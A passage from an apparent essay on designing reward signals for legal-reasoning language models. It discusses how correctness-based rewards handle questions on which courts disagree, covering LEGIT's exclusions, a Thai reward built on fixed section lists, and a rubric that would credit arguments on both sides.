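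### Questions on which lawyers disagree

All three rewards need an authority to define the right answer, as would the correctness term that Sahoo and Shenk suggested adding to their formula. This works well for a settled deadline, but in the inventory case a competent lawyer could have argued for the taxpayer. A reward based on who won would penalize that argument even if it stated the law accurately and disclosed the authority against it. The policy would learn to predict court decisions, which is useful to a client deciding whether to sue but less useful to one who has been sued and needs a defence.

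LEGIT avoids part of the problem by excluding cases that involve damages, shares of fault or compensation for pain and suffering, where judges have discretion, so its results provide no evidence about how to reward answers to such questions. The Thai reward has one list of correct sections for each question, so it would penalise a defensible answer that relied on a different section.

One possible solution is to build on the LEGIT trees, which already record both parties' arguments. Where courts are divided, a rubric could stop awarding points for a particular conclusion and instead reward presenting the best supported argument on each side and saying clearly that the question is open. But the same rubric would also reward an answer to the tenant's question that treats the 21-day deadline as debatable. Lawyers would first have to mark which questions were open, in which jurisdiction and on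 what date, and update those labels when a higher court settled the point. No published legal reward seems to do this yet.
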